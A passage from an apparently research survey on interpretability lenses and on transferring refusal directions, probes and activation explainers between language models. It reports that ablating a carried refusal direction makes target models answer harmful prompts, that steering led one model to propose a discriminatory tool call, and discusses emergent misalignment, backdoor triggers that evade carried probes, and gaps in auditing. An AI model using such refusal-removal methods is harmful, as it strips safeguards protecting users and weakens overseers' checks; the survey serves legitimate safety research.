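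When Elie compared the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, they formed three bands: one near the input, a long one in the middle and a small one near the output. This resembles Claude more closely than the four or five bands in Qwen 3.6 27B do. The number of bands also depends on the lens, since a modified version called the R-lens gives only two or three on Qwen 3.6 27B. Exact boundaries are therefore a weak basis for comparing models. Some researchers still apply Claude's boundaries to other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* averages its readings over layers 24 to 58, because the workspace in Claude lies between 38% and 92% of the depth. This prevents anyone from picking the layers that give the best result, but the band may not fit the new model.

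Elie also tested whether the middle layers hold information for longer than other layers, as the word "workspace" suggests. The test nudges an activation and measures how much the final layer changes a given number of tokens later. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of nudging a middle layer barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens. In a repeat on two models with texts of 4,096 tokens, this plateau disappeared. In the Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens fell from 56% to 26% of the effect at 12 tokens, and kept declining at longer distances. The effect lasted longest for early layers and faded fastest for the last layers. If the result holds, the middle layers are not special in how long they keep information.

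Elie, who disclaims expertise in the field, says that the AI model Fable helped think of the experiments, ran them almost autonomously on a computing cluster and wrote the article. The data are public, and every number in the article was recalculated from the result files. Recalculation catches copying errors but not design mistakes, which can easily produce an interesting finding, as the false plateau shows. The similarity scores are the most reliable results, because the calculation is simple and other groups also find bands. The results on how long effects last are better treated as tentative until someone else repeats them, especially since the long-text measurements cover only two models.

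### A failure on GPT-2

The clearest negative result comes from GPT-2, a much older model. The forum post *J-Lens* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on the small and medium versions, which have 124 and 355 million parameters. At each layer, it measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model was about to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, the J-lens ranked it 220th and the logit lens 221st. The J-lens also gave lower probabilities to the next few tokens, which it should have been good at predicting.

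A faulty implementation is unlikely. With J set to leave activations unchanged, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its gradients matched direct measurements almost perfectly. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference. Three other explanations are more plausible:

- **The test favours the logit lens.** Predicting the next token is what the logit lens approximates. Researchers want the J-lens for unspoken intermediates such as "spider", and the post did not test any.
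- **GPT-2 is unusually easy for the logit lens.** The post cites earlier research in which the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, so there was less for the J-lens to correct.
- **Outliers spoil the average.** Skipping the first 16 tokens when fitting improved the median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost at every layer, but these gains suggest that very large activations at early positions had distorted the Jacobian.

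The first explanation does not fully account for the gap in the test on later tokens. Bad calibration could explain part of it, because the test scored the words' probabilities and not just their ranking. But on GPT-2 medium the gap was larger for tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should have had its greatest advantage.

Small size alone may not be the problem, since the J-lens gave sensible readings on Gemma-3-4B, and *JLence* describes a reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. Testing two-hop questions on GPT-2 would be more informative, if the model can answer any.

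The post also describes a mistake that could affect other lens studies. With only the largest 1% of the entries in J kept, the J-lens gave just nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas and spaces, yet it appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by always listing them.

### Clearer readings in early layers and in mixture-of-experts models

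The J-lens gives mostly noise in early layers, either because those layers contain nothing that a word can describe or because errors build up as the gradient passes back through the network. The post *R-lens* tests the second possibility by changing how the gradient is calculated, while the model itself runs exactly as before. Its three changes come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation:

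- The calculation treats the number that each normalisation step divides by as a constant.
- It does the same with the curved part of the MLP's gate.
- Where the MLP multiplies two quantities, it gives each half of the credit.

The last change corrects double counting. Suppose the two quantities being multiplied both equal an input x, so the output is x². At x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 18, twice the real output. Halving the gradient to 3 before multiplying gives 9.

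MoE models need further changes. The R-lens treats every expert as an ordinary MLP and holds the router's choices fixed. The settings for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also multiply the gradient by 4 for the expert that processes every token. According to the *artifacts* page, this version gave the best readings of several the team tried, so its advantage on these two models may be somewhat inflated. The lens for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses only the three basic changes.

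In tests like those on Claude, the R-lens put the intermediate concept among its top ten words more often than the J-lens did, except on the smallest dense model and the smallest MoE model. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

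Such early readings could be words associated with the current token that the model never uses. To check, the team removed the intermediate's direction from the activations on 30 two-hop questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, so the R-lens directions seem to matter more to the answer.

This weakens one part of the workspace claim. The noisy first third of Claude looked like a stage before the workspace begins, but some of the early-layer noise in open models came from the lens, so Claude's early layers may also contain readable concepts. Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, addresses a different weakness, the use of one average for all contexts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian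 within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices using a separate weight for each.

### Which directions the lens favours

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, so it is not obvious why the lens works. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, from October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength of any direction v in the lens is a product of three factors:

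|J v| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect of a nudge along v on the final layer. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later tokens, and context coherence, ρ_c, is the share of the remainder that is left after averaging over contexts. Suppose a nudge moves the final activation by 2 on average, and averaging over later tokens leaves 1.5 in each context, so ρ_τ is 0.75. If the effect points the opposite way in a quarter of the contexts, averaging over contexts cancels half of the remaining effect, so ρ_c is 0.5. The strength is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75.

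The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and similar in every context. A document's topic has such effects, while a word's part of speech changes too quickly. This preference explains several of the Claude results without assuming a workspace. If Claude has to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the concept stays constant across tokens, so the lens should find it easily. The formula also does not include how much activations vary along v, so the lens can select directions that account for very little of the variance, as it did in Claude. The theory does not settle whether a workspace exists, and it does not explain away the swap experiments, which show what the directions do in particular prompts.

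Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. In all four models, the three factors were highest for the strongest lens directions and declined steadily for weaker ones. Directions from three other methods were far less ordered. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, produced large effects, and on Qwen3-14B it matched the lens from about the fifth direction on. The values also fell much faster in Qwen3-14B than in the smaller models, so fewer directions had large and consistent effects.

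The lens thus selects the same kind of direction in all three families, at least at the one layer examined and with one set of fitting texts. This result is for the main directions of the matrix J, though, not the vectors for individual words that the workspace experiments use. Each word's vector is a mixture of these main directions.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the readout as a prediction of a few concepts that the model will soon express. The two accounts are compatible, because the lens can give more weight to directions with lasting effects even if most of its total signal concerns the next few words. Elie's measurements fit this, since at most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached even the next token.

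## Carrying a refusal direction or a probe from one model into another

J-lens vectors are partly similar across models from different developers. This fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models trained on different data and for different goals converge on a shared representation. If they do, a direction or probe built on one model should work on another after a change of coordinates. Published tests of this have given conflicting results, and the differences seem to come largely from the prompts researchers use to estimate the change of coordinates.

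### Fitting a map between two residual streams

The model that a tool comes from is called the source, and the model that receives it is the target. Researchers run the same prompts through both and record one activation per prompt from each, usually at the last token and at the same relative depth. The prompts need no labels. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimises

|Y − XW|² + λ|W|²

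Each row of X is the source's activation for one prompt, minus the source's average activation. The matching row of Y is the target's activation for the same prompt, minus the target's average. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small, so that the map doesn't fit accidental details of the prompts. The solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Mapping a whole activation means subtracting the source's average, multiplying by W and adding the target's average. A refusal direction is a difference between two means, so the averages cancel and it only needs to be multiplied by W. The two models can have different widths. For example, if the source has two coordinates, the target has three, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), then the source direction (2, 1) becomes 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 3) in the target.

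Armstrong and colleagues judge a carried tool by comparing it with the tool that the target's own labelled data would give:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of target's own tool − effect of no tool)

If a target model refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 82% with its own refusal direction and 42% with one carried from another model, the recovery is 40/80, or 50%. Recovery is above 100% if the carried tool works better than the target's own, and below zero if it makes the result worse.

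### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as a source for each of the other ten, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- **A refusal direction**, the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it to see whether the target would refuse harmless prompts, and ablated it to see whether the target would stop refusing harmful ones.
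- **A correctness direction**, which points from wrong answers towards right ones, averaged over 50 multiple-choice questions. It picks the answer whose activation scores highest. The tests were ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
- **A sentiment probe**, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

They left out a target model when its own tool had too little effect for a transferred tool to recover. Mistral-7B, for example, rarely refuses, so the refusal test excludes it, leaving 10 targets and 100 pairs.

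The main variable was the set of prompts used to fit the map. The general set had 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. It was supplemented with unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is applied to, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal. The table gives average recovery, except for sentiment, where it gives accuracy. The target model's own sentiment probe was 89.5% accurate.

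| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, adding | Refusal, ablating | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General, plus prompts of the tool's kind | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
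| General, but carrying a random direction | 0% | 2% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to reach 102%. Over five random draws for each pair, 97% of the runs recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. Correctness needed more data. On ARC, adding the answers to 10 questions per dataset gave 43%, and reaching 88% took 200 questions per dataset.

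The ARC result also shows that prompts on the right topic may not be enough. The general set contained 600 ARC questions without answers, but the correctness direction is applied to activations from a question followed by a candidate answer, which the map had never received.

Adding control directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the carried direction did not work merely by disturbing the target model. The changes also went beyond wording. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated a carried direction, a separate safety classifier flagged 33% to 54% of the answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 53% when they ablated the target's own direction and 6% to 8% when they ablated a random direction or none.

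Ablation gained less from the extra prompts because it removes one direction at every layer, while the map matches the two models at only one layer. When the researchers fitted a map and ablated a separate direction at each layer, the target model refused 9% of harmful prompts with the carried directions ablated, compared with 8% with its own directions ablated.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared refusal at only one steering strength per target, which can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering the same model in a chat and in an agent that uses tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the two effects ran from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. Armstrong and colleagues did check the whole range of strengths for one draw of prompts. Recovery was 95% with the extra prompts and 67% with general ones, so the gap is smaller than 102% against 54%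 but still clear.

### What a recovery of 102% is evidence for

Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that its mechanism corresponds across models, but the 102% figure is weaker support for this than it seems. A map fitted partly on harmful and harmless prompts can learn how the target separates the two. It would then send any source direction that separates them to roughly the target's refusal direction, even if the source model used its direction quite differently. The 54% figure from ordinary questions is better evidence of shared structure, because those prompts were not chosen to contrast harmful and harmless requests.

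Carrying a refusal direction also saves no labelling. Someone who has sorted 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts can compute the direction in the target model itself. In the same runs, the direction computed this way recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the carried one.

Correctness and sentiment are more useful cases. The map is given a mix of right and wrong answers, or of good and bad reviews, without labels, so the information that distinguishes them has to come from the source model. The main direction of variation in the target's own activations, which can also be found without labels, did worse than using no tool on ARC and was 22 percentage points less accurate on sentiment than the target's own probe. The carried ARC direction helped about as much as 25 labelled questions would have. A sentiment probe carried over using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built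 in the target from 10 labelled reviews.

Family and size made little difference once the map had the right prompts. Refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B with 101% recovery, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Size mattered more on ARC, where recovery ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest source models but was at least 86% for every source with 2.6 billion parameters or more. TruthfulQA and sentiment tools transferred in both directions between base and instruction-tuned models, with 93% to 101% recovery.

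With only general prompts, average refusal recovery varied widely by target model, from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. It also depended on the source model. One can choose a source without labels by putting its mapped activations into the target and measuring how much they disturb the target's next-token predictions. Choosing the source that disturbed them least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

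### The coverage score

A map can learn about a direction only if the activations it was fitted on vary along that direction. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a number. Suppose that the target's activations depend linearly on the source's,

y = xA + b + noise

where A is the true but unknown matrix. If δ is the source's tool, the target's own tool is δA on average. Putting this relation into the formula for W shows that the carried tool is, on average,

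δ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX A

The two expressions differ only by the factor in the middle. Along each principal direction of the fitting data, this factor multiplies the tool's component by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the data's squared deviations from the mean in that direction. The component stays almost unchanged when s is much larger than the penalty λ, and shrinks to almost nothing when s is close to zero. The coverage score c is the length of δ after this shrinking, divided by its original length.

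If a source has two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, a penalty of 9 multiplies a tool's first coordinate by 100/109, or 0.917, and its second by 1/10. The tool (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.55, 0.08), which has length 0.56, so c is about 0.56. If new prompts raise the second variance to 91, the second factor rises to 91/100, the tool becomes (0.55, 0.73), and c rises to about 0.91.

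The change in angle matters more for steering than the loss of length, because researchers rescale the direction before adding it. If A leaves vectors unchanged, the first carried tool points 45 degrees away from the correct direction and the second less than one degree away. A tool that scores 0.91 can therefore have a nearly perfect direction, as long as all its parts shrink about equally.

The general result limits the angle θ between the average carried tool and the average native one:

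sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), with κ = |A| |δ| / |δA|

Here |A| is the most that A can stretch any vector. κ is 1 if A stretches the tool by that maximum, and larger if the tool has only a weak counterpart in the target. Even at c = 0.995, the average for refusal with the extra prompts, the limit guarantees nothing once κ reaches 10.

The proof assumes that the same linear relation holds for the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the tool, and that the noise averages to zero for any source activation. It also does not account for the rescaling of each mapped activation to length 1 in the experiments. The linear assumption looks reasonable for these models. A nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more of the variance, and maps fitted to small groups of similar prompts did no better than a single global map.

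Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage and performance had a rank correlation of about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, but only 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But the runs used maps fitted on very different prompts, and most of the pattern comes from differences between kinds of map. When every pair used the general map, coverage did not predict which pairs would transfer refusal well (a correlation of −0.05). A researcher can use coverage to detect that a map was fitted without the right prompts, but not to explain why Qwen2.5-7B responds so much less than Gemma-2-2B to the same kind of map.

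### Maps that fail outside their own domain

Coverage is a good explanation for one earlier failure. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) fitted maps for 20 pairs of models and measured R², the share of variance in the target's activations that the map predicts. R² was about 0.50 on verbal reasoning and 0.40 on mathematics. When a map fitted on verbal reasoning was used on mathematics, or the reverse, R² averaged −3.83, far worse than always predicting the mean. The paper concluded that each domain has its own geometry.

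The later study, by the same three researchers and two others, suggests a simpler cause. A map fitted on one domain again failed on the others, with an average R² of −1.94. But a single map fitted on all nine domains had an average R² of 0.47, almost the same as nine specialised maps. One linear map can therefore work across all nine domains if it is fitted on all of them. When one domain was left out of the fitting data, R² on that domain was −0.62.

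A failed transfer with a narrow map is therefore no evidence that two models represent a concept differently. In the two-coordinate example, a tool carried with poor coverage would point 45 degrees away from where it should even if the source and target were the same model.

Languages show a similar pattern. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* moved directions that steer the output language between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On a Bulgarian–English test, the 2B model's own direction succeeded 31% of the time, while the direction transferred from the 9B model succeeded 1% of the time. Directions for languages common in web text transferred better. Limited coverage would explain this if the text used to fit the map contained little Bulgarian, but small models may also represent rare languages less consistently.

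A direction carried into another model can still have an effect when the map was fitted on data that covers the concept poorly. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) carried emotion directions between models that process both images and text. In four pairings, maps fitted on neutral faces produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.72 to the target model's own (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). With maps fitted on unrelated images, the similarity fell to between 0.39 and 0.49, but adding and subtracting the directions still shifted the target's responses in opposite ways.

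In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted their maps using only harmless prompts, all of them requests to use tools. They estimated a direction associated with unsafe tool calls in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and carried it into larger versions with up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, Ministral-3-14B refused to screen out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, but it proposed a tool call to do so when they added either the direction from the 8B version or its own. Because the fitting prompts involved tool use, they may have covered much of what the direction measures. Armstrong and colleagues would probably have benefited less from harmless chat prompts alone.

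### Carried directions that do no better than random ones

The result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) is harder to explain. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on insecure code. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated topics. To test the models, Syed counted how many of 115 ordinary, non-coding questions got a reply containing code.

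Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced this count by 21 to 51. Directions carried from another family reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs. But random directions, or ones at right angles to the carried direction, had comparable effects. The carried directions therefore changed behaviour, but there was no evidence that they did so because they represented misalignment.

The limited range of data used to fit the maps may be part of the explanation. Syed fitted each map on the 115 test questions, at the last layer and with a fixed penalty of 1. A set of 115 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 114 directions, while activations in Gemma-2-2B, one of the four models, have 2,304 coordinates. The misalignment direction is the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of its original on the same questions. A map fitted on activations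 from only one of the two models would have had little chance to learn that direction.

Steering strength is another likely cause. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors as long as the model's own direction had almost no effect. The transferred vectors were therefore probably longer, and vectors of that length may suppress code whatever their direction. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every direction and setting its strength from the target model's own activations. Repeating Syed's experiment with rescaled directions and a map fitted on both versions of each model would show whether emergent misalignment transfers less well than refusal.

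### Small models

According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) reported that steering across architectures works for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. But in Armstrong and colleagues' own study, the two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Recovery is the transferred direction's effect divided by the effect of the target's own direction, so a small model can score high even if it is hard to steer.

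Small models seem harder to steer, even with their own directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 concepts in five Pythia models. Five concepts were steerable in the 160-million-parameter model and nine in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had already carried directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They fitted their maps on each task's own data, as Armstrong and colleagues note, so their success is consistent with the coverage account. *VERS* (2026) shows that a direction from a small model can work in much larger models of the same family. A direction from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, after the researchers tuned its strength for each model.

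### Replacing a whole activation

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer a model's entire state instead of a single direction, so that Pythia-160M could pass an intermediate step of its reasoning to Pythia-410M. The mapped activations closely matched the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The larger model answered 8.8% of the questions correctly on its own and 9.3% with a small amount of the mapped activation added, a difference well within chance. Fully replacing its activations with the mapped ones cut the score to 0.3%, or 0.8% after they corrected the mapped activations' length.

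The lack of improvement is weak evidence about transfer, because the smaller model probably had nothing useful to pass on. When it sent its partner ordinary text instead, the score was 8.3%. The damage from replacement is more informative. A substituted activation has to be accurate in every direction that later layers use, and average similarity can be high even when there are errors in small but important directions. Carrying over a refusal direction requires accuracy only about refusal, because the rest of the target's activation stays in place.

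*Thinking in Different Spaces* also replaced a smaller model's whole activations with ones mapped from a larger model, which corrected about a quarter of the smaller model's mistakes on average. The number of mistakes corrected had almost no correlation with how well the map fitted (−0.07). Coverage can't explain this, because it concerns what the map has learned, not how sensitive the target model is to the map's remaining errors.

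### Gemma and maps across many layers

Two studies weaken the finding that model family matters little. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compared ten directions, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, across five families without fitting a map between models. It described each direction by its cosine similarity to a model's activations on 300 general prompts, called anchors, so every model has the same 300 coordinates, whatever its width. The average similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and the other four.

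Their method assumes that the angles between activations are already similar in both models, while a regression can stretch and rotate the activations. Gemma may therefore represent the same concepts with different angles between them and still be linearly related to the other models. This would explain why Armstrong and colleagues had no trouble with Gemma once they had suitable prompts.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) also found weaker matches with Gemma in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They questioned the usual practice of pairing each layer with one layer at the same relative depth. To predict each target layer, their network, MATCHA, takes a weighted mixture of all the source layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, and converts it into the target's coordinates. In 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters,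 each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Allowing only one source layer made the predictions much worse.

They used the map the opposite way from Armstrong and colleagues. They steered a model that had no refusal direction of its own by translating its activation into a model that had one, applying the direction there, and translating the change back. This suppressed refusals more often than the simpler maps did on three sets of harmful prompts.

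They also carried over probes that detect hallucination, which here means wrong answers to trivia questions. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. "Deeper" and "shallower" refer to the number of layers.

| Activations from, probe from | One layer at the same relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Models of equal depth | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Deeper model, shallower model | 0.654 | 0.658 |
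| Shallower model, deeper model | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The mixture of layers improved detection, but only to a modest level. Sudakov and colleagues fitted the maps on about a thousand general instructions, not on trivia questions. Armstrong and colleagues got much larger gains by adding prompts of the right kind, so adding such prompts may matter more than finding a better way to match layers.

### Untested cases

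None of these studies carried a direction or probe into or out of a closed frontier model. Fitting a map between two models requires activations from both on the same prompts, so only Anthropic could fit one between Claude and Qwen. The closest available evidence comes from open models of up to 72 billion parameters, or up to 235 billion within the Qwen3 family.

A more serious gap for auditing is behaviours that the auditor doesn't know how to prompt. The coverage score uses the prompts that defined the tool, so an auditor can check whether a map covers, for example, known examples of deception, but not whether it covers the situations in which a particular target model deceives. If a model misbehaves only after a secret trigger, the prompts used to fit the map will almost certainly not include that trigger. A probe carried over from another model is then only weak evidence that the behaviour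 is absent if it finds nothing.

Reasoning models may need separate tests too. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not carry over cleanly to a sibling with the same architecture that was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model.

Armstrong and colleagues' results cover only linear directions and a linear probe, and they never used the correctness or sentiment tools for steering. Larger tools may need more than a map between models. For example, a sparse autoencoder still needs training after it is carried over, though *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* found that starting from a small model's autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

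## One explainer for several models

An activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a whole language model, and nearly all the ones described so far started as copies of the model they explain. This usually works better than starting from another model, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. But it means training a new explainer for every model. Less training would be needed if one explainer could explain the activations of several models, including models from different families.

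### Why foreign explainers do worse

One possible reason is what the survey calls the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can access its own internal variables in a way that an outsider cannot. A simpler reason is that a copy of the target model already uses the target's coordinates, while an explainer built from a different model has to learn them.

Li, Guo and colleagues compared several explainers on the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They trained each one on labelled features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), then tested it on new features and on ordinary activations. The first score is a judge model's rating of how well the description matched the existing label. The second is the correlation between the real activations and those predicted from the description. Both are multiplied by 100.

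| Explainer | New SAE features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Qwen did only slightly worse than Llama on features like those it had trained on. On ordinary activations, it did worse than copying the label of the nearest known feature. The two 70B rows suggest that differences in coordinates explain much of the gap. Fitting a map between the two models' activations before training nearly tripled the score on ordinary activations, even though the explainer otherwise had the same knowledge of Llama-3.1-8B.

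It is less clear whether any advantage remains when coordinates no longer matter. In a text-only task, the same team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained the same two model families to predict their own and each other's behaviour under changed prompts, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

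In an earlier attempt to cross model families, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* trained a Ministral-8B explainer to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Its average accuracy on six kinds of factual question was 8%, compared with 64% for an explainer made from Llama. Inadequate training may be the cause, according to the paper.

### The Universal Activation Verbalizer

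*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives the foreign explainer much more help with the coordinates. Its method, UAV, uses one language model as a decoder for activations from several others, called donors. A separate network, the adapter, connects each donor to the decoder. In the main set-up, the donor is Llama-3.1-8B and the decoder is Qwen3-4B:

1. Llama reads a text of up to 64 tokens, and the software saves one activation from layer 27 of 32.
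2. The adapter turns this activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, into 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers each. These "soft tokens" go into Qwen's prompt in place of word embeddings.
3. In the alignment stage, Qwen stays frozen. Training adjusts the adapter until Qwen can use the soft tokens to reproduce the text that Llama had read.
4. In the instruction-tuning stage, the adapter and a LoRA on Qwen train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts.

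The adapter has about 241 million parameters, so it is small only compared with the decoder. It works for one layer of one donor. To add another donor, researchers can repeat both stages or use adapter-only transfer, which keeps the LoRA from an earlier donor and trains only a new adapter.

The team tested UAV on 1,500 questions of three kinds. Classification questions asked about properties such as topic, sentiment and intent. Fact questions asked about details in Wikipedia passages, and gist questions asked for a summary. The table gives BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. The team trained the oracles and LatentQA explainers in the table, each to read its own model.

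| Donor | Explainer | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.315 | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, same decoder, LoRA from Llama | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-4B | activation oracle | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | 0.308 | 0.349 | 0.309 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, Llama-3.1-8B decoder | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
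| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder, LoRA from Qwen | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | activation oracle | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | 0.348 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.370 |

Qwen read Llama's activations about as well as the explainers made from Llama did. Using Llama as the decoder instead raised the score by only 0.010, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Changing the decoder hurt performance on facts most, probably because small errors in the adapter matter more for a name or a date than for a topic. UAV's large lead over the Qwen oracle is less meaningful than it looks, because that oracle did unusually badly on facts, while LatentQA, which also reads only its own model, came close to UAV.

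With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, the overall score was 0.354 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B. The method therefore works in all four families, but the differences are too small to show that one family is easier to read than another.

The answers were often unreliable despite the competitive scores. Two judge models compared 50 answers about facts and 50 about gist with the source texts. Qwen3-4B was apparently both donor and decoder for these answers. The judges rated the topic as at least partly right in 64% to 70% of the answers about facts, but the details in only 24% to 30%. For gist, the figures were 8% to 16% for topic and 4% to 6% for details. For a text about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, UAV's answer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees.

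### Decoder size and ablations

Larger decoders mostly did better. For Llama's activations, the overall BERTScore was 0.323 with a Qwen3 decoder of 0.6B parameters, 0.369 with 4B, 0.368 with 8B and 0.388 with 14B. The 8B decoder did better than the 4B one on the other measures, which count matching words and characters. Decoder size made little difference to classification but more of a difference to facts.

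The team removed parts of the system to find out where the answers came from. The original decoder did badly without an activation, and also with an untrained adapter. Even without an activation, the fine-tuned decoder did much better on classification, because it had learned what answers to such questions usually look like, but it remained much weaker on facts and gist. The classification scores are therefore poor evidence that UAV reads activations, and the fact scores are better evidence.

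Skipping the alignment stage lowered all the scores. This fits the earlier result with Llama-3.1-70B, and it may explain why the Ministral explainer failed, since it had no separate alignment stage.

Training an existing explainer on a new kind of question can make it worse at the old ones. When the team trained a version first on classification and gist, then on facts, its BERTScore on facts rose from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all three together gave 0.361 on facts and 0.314 on the original tasks.

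### Describing Qwen's features with Gemma's NLA

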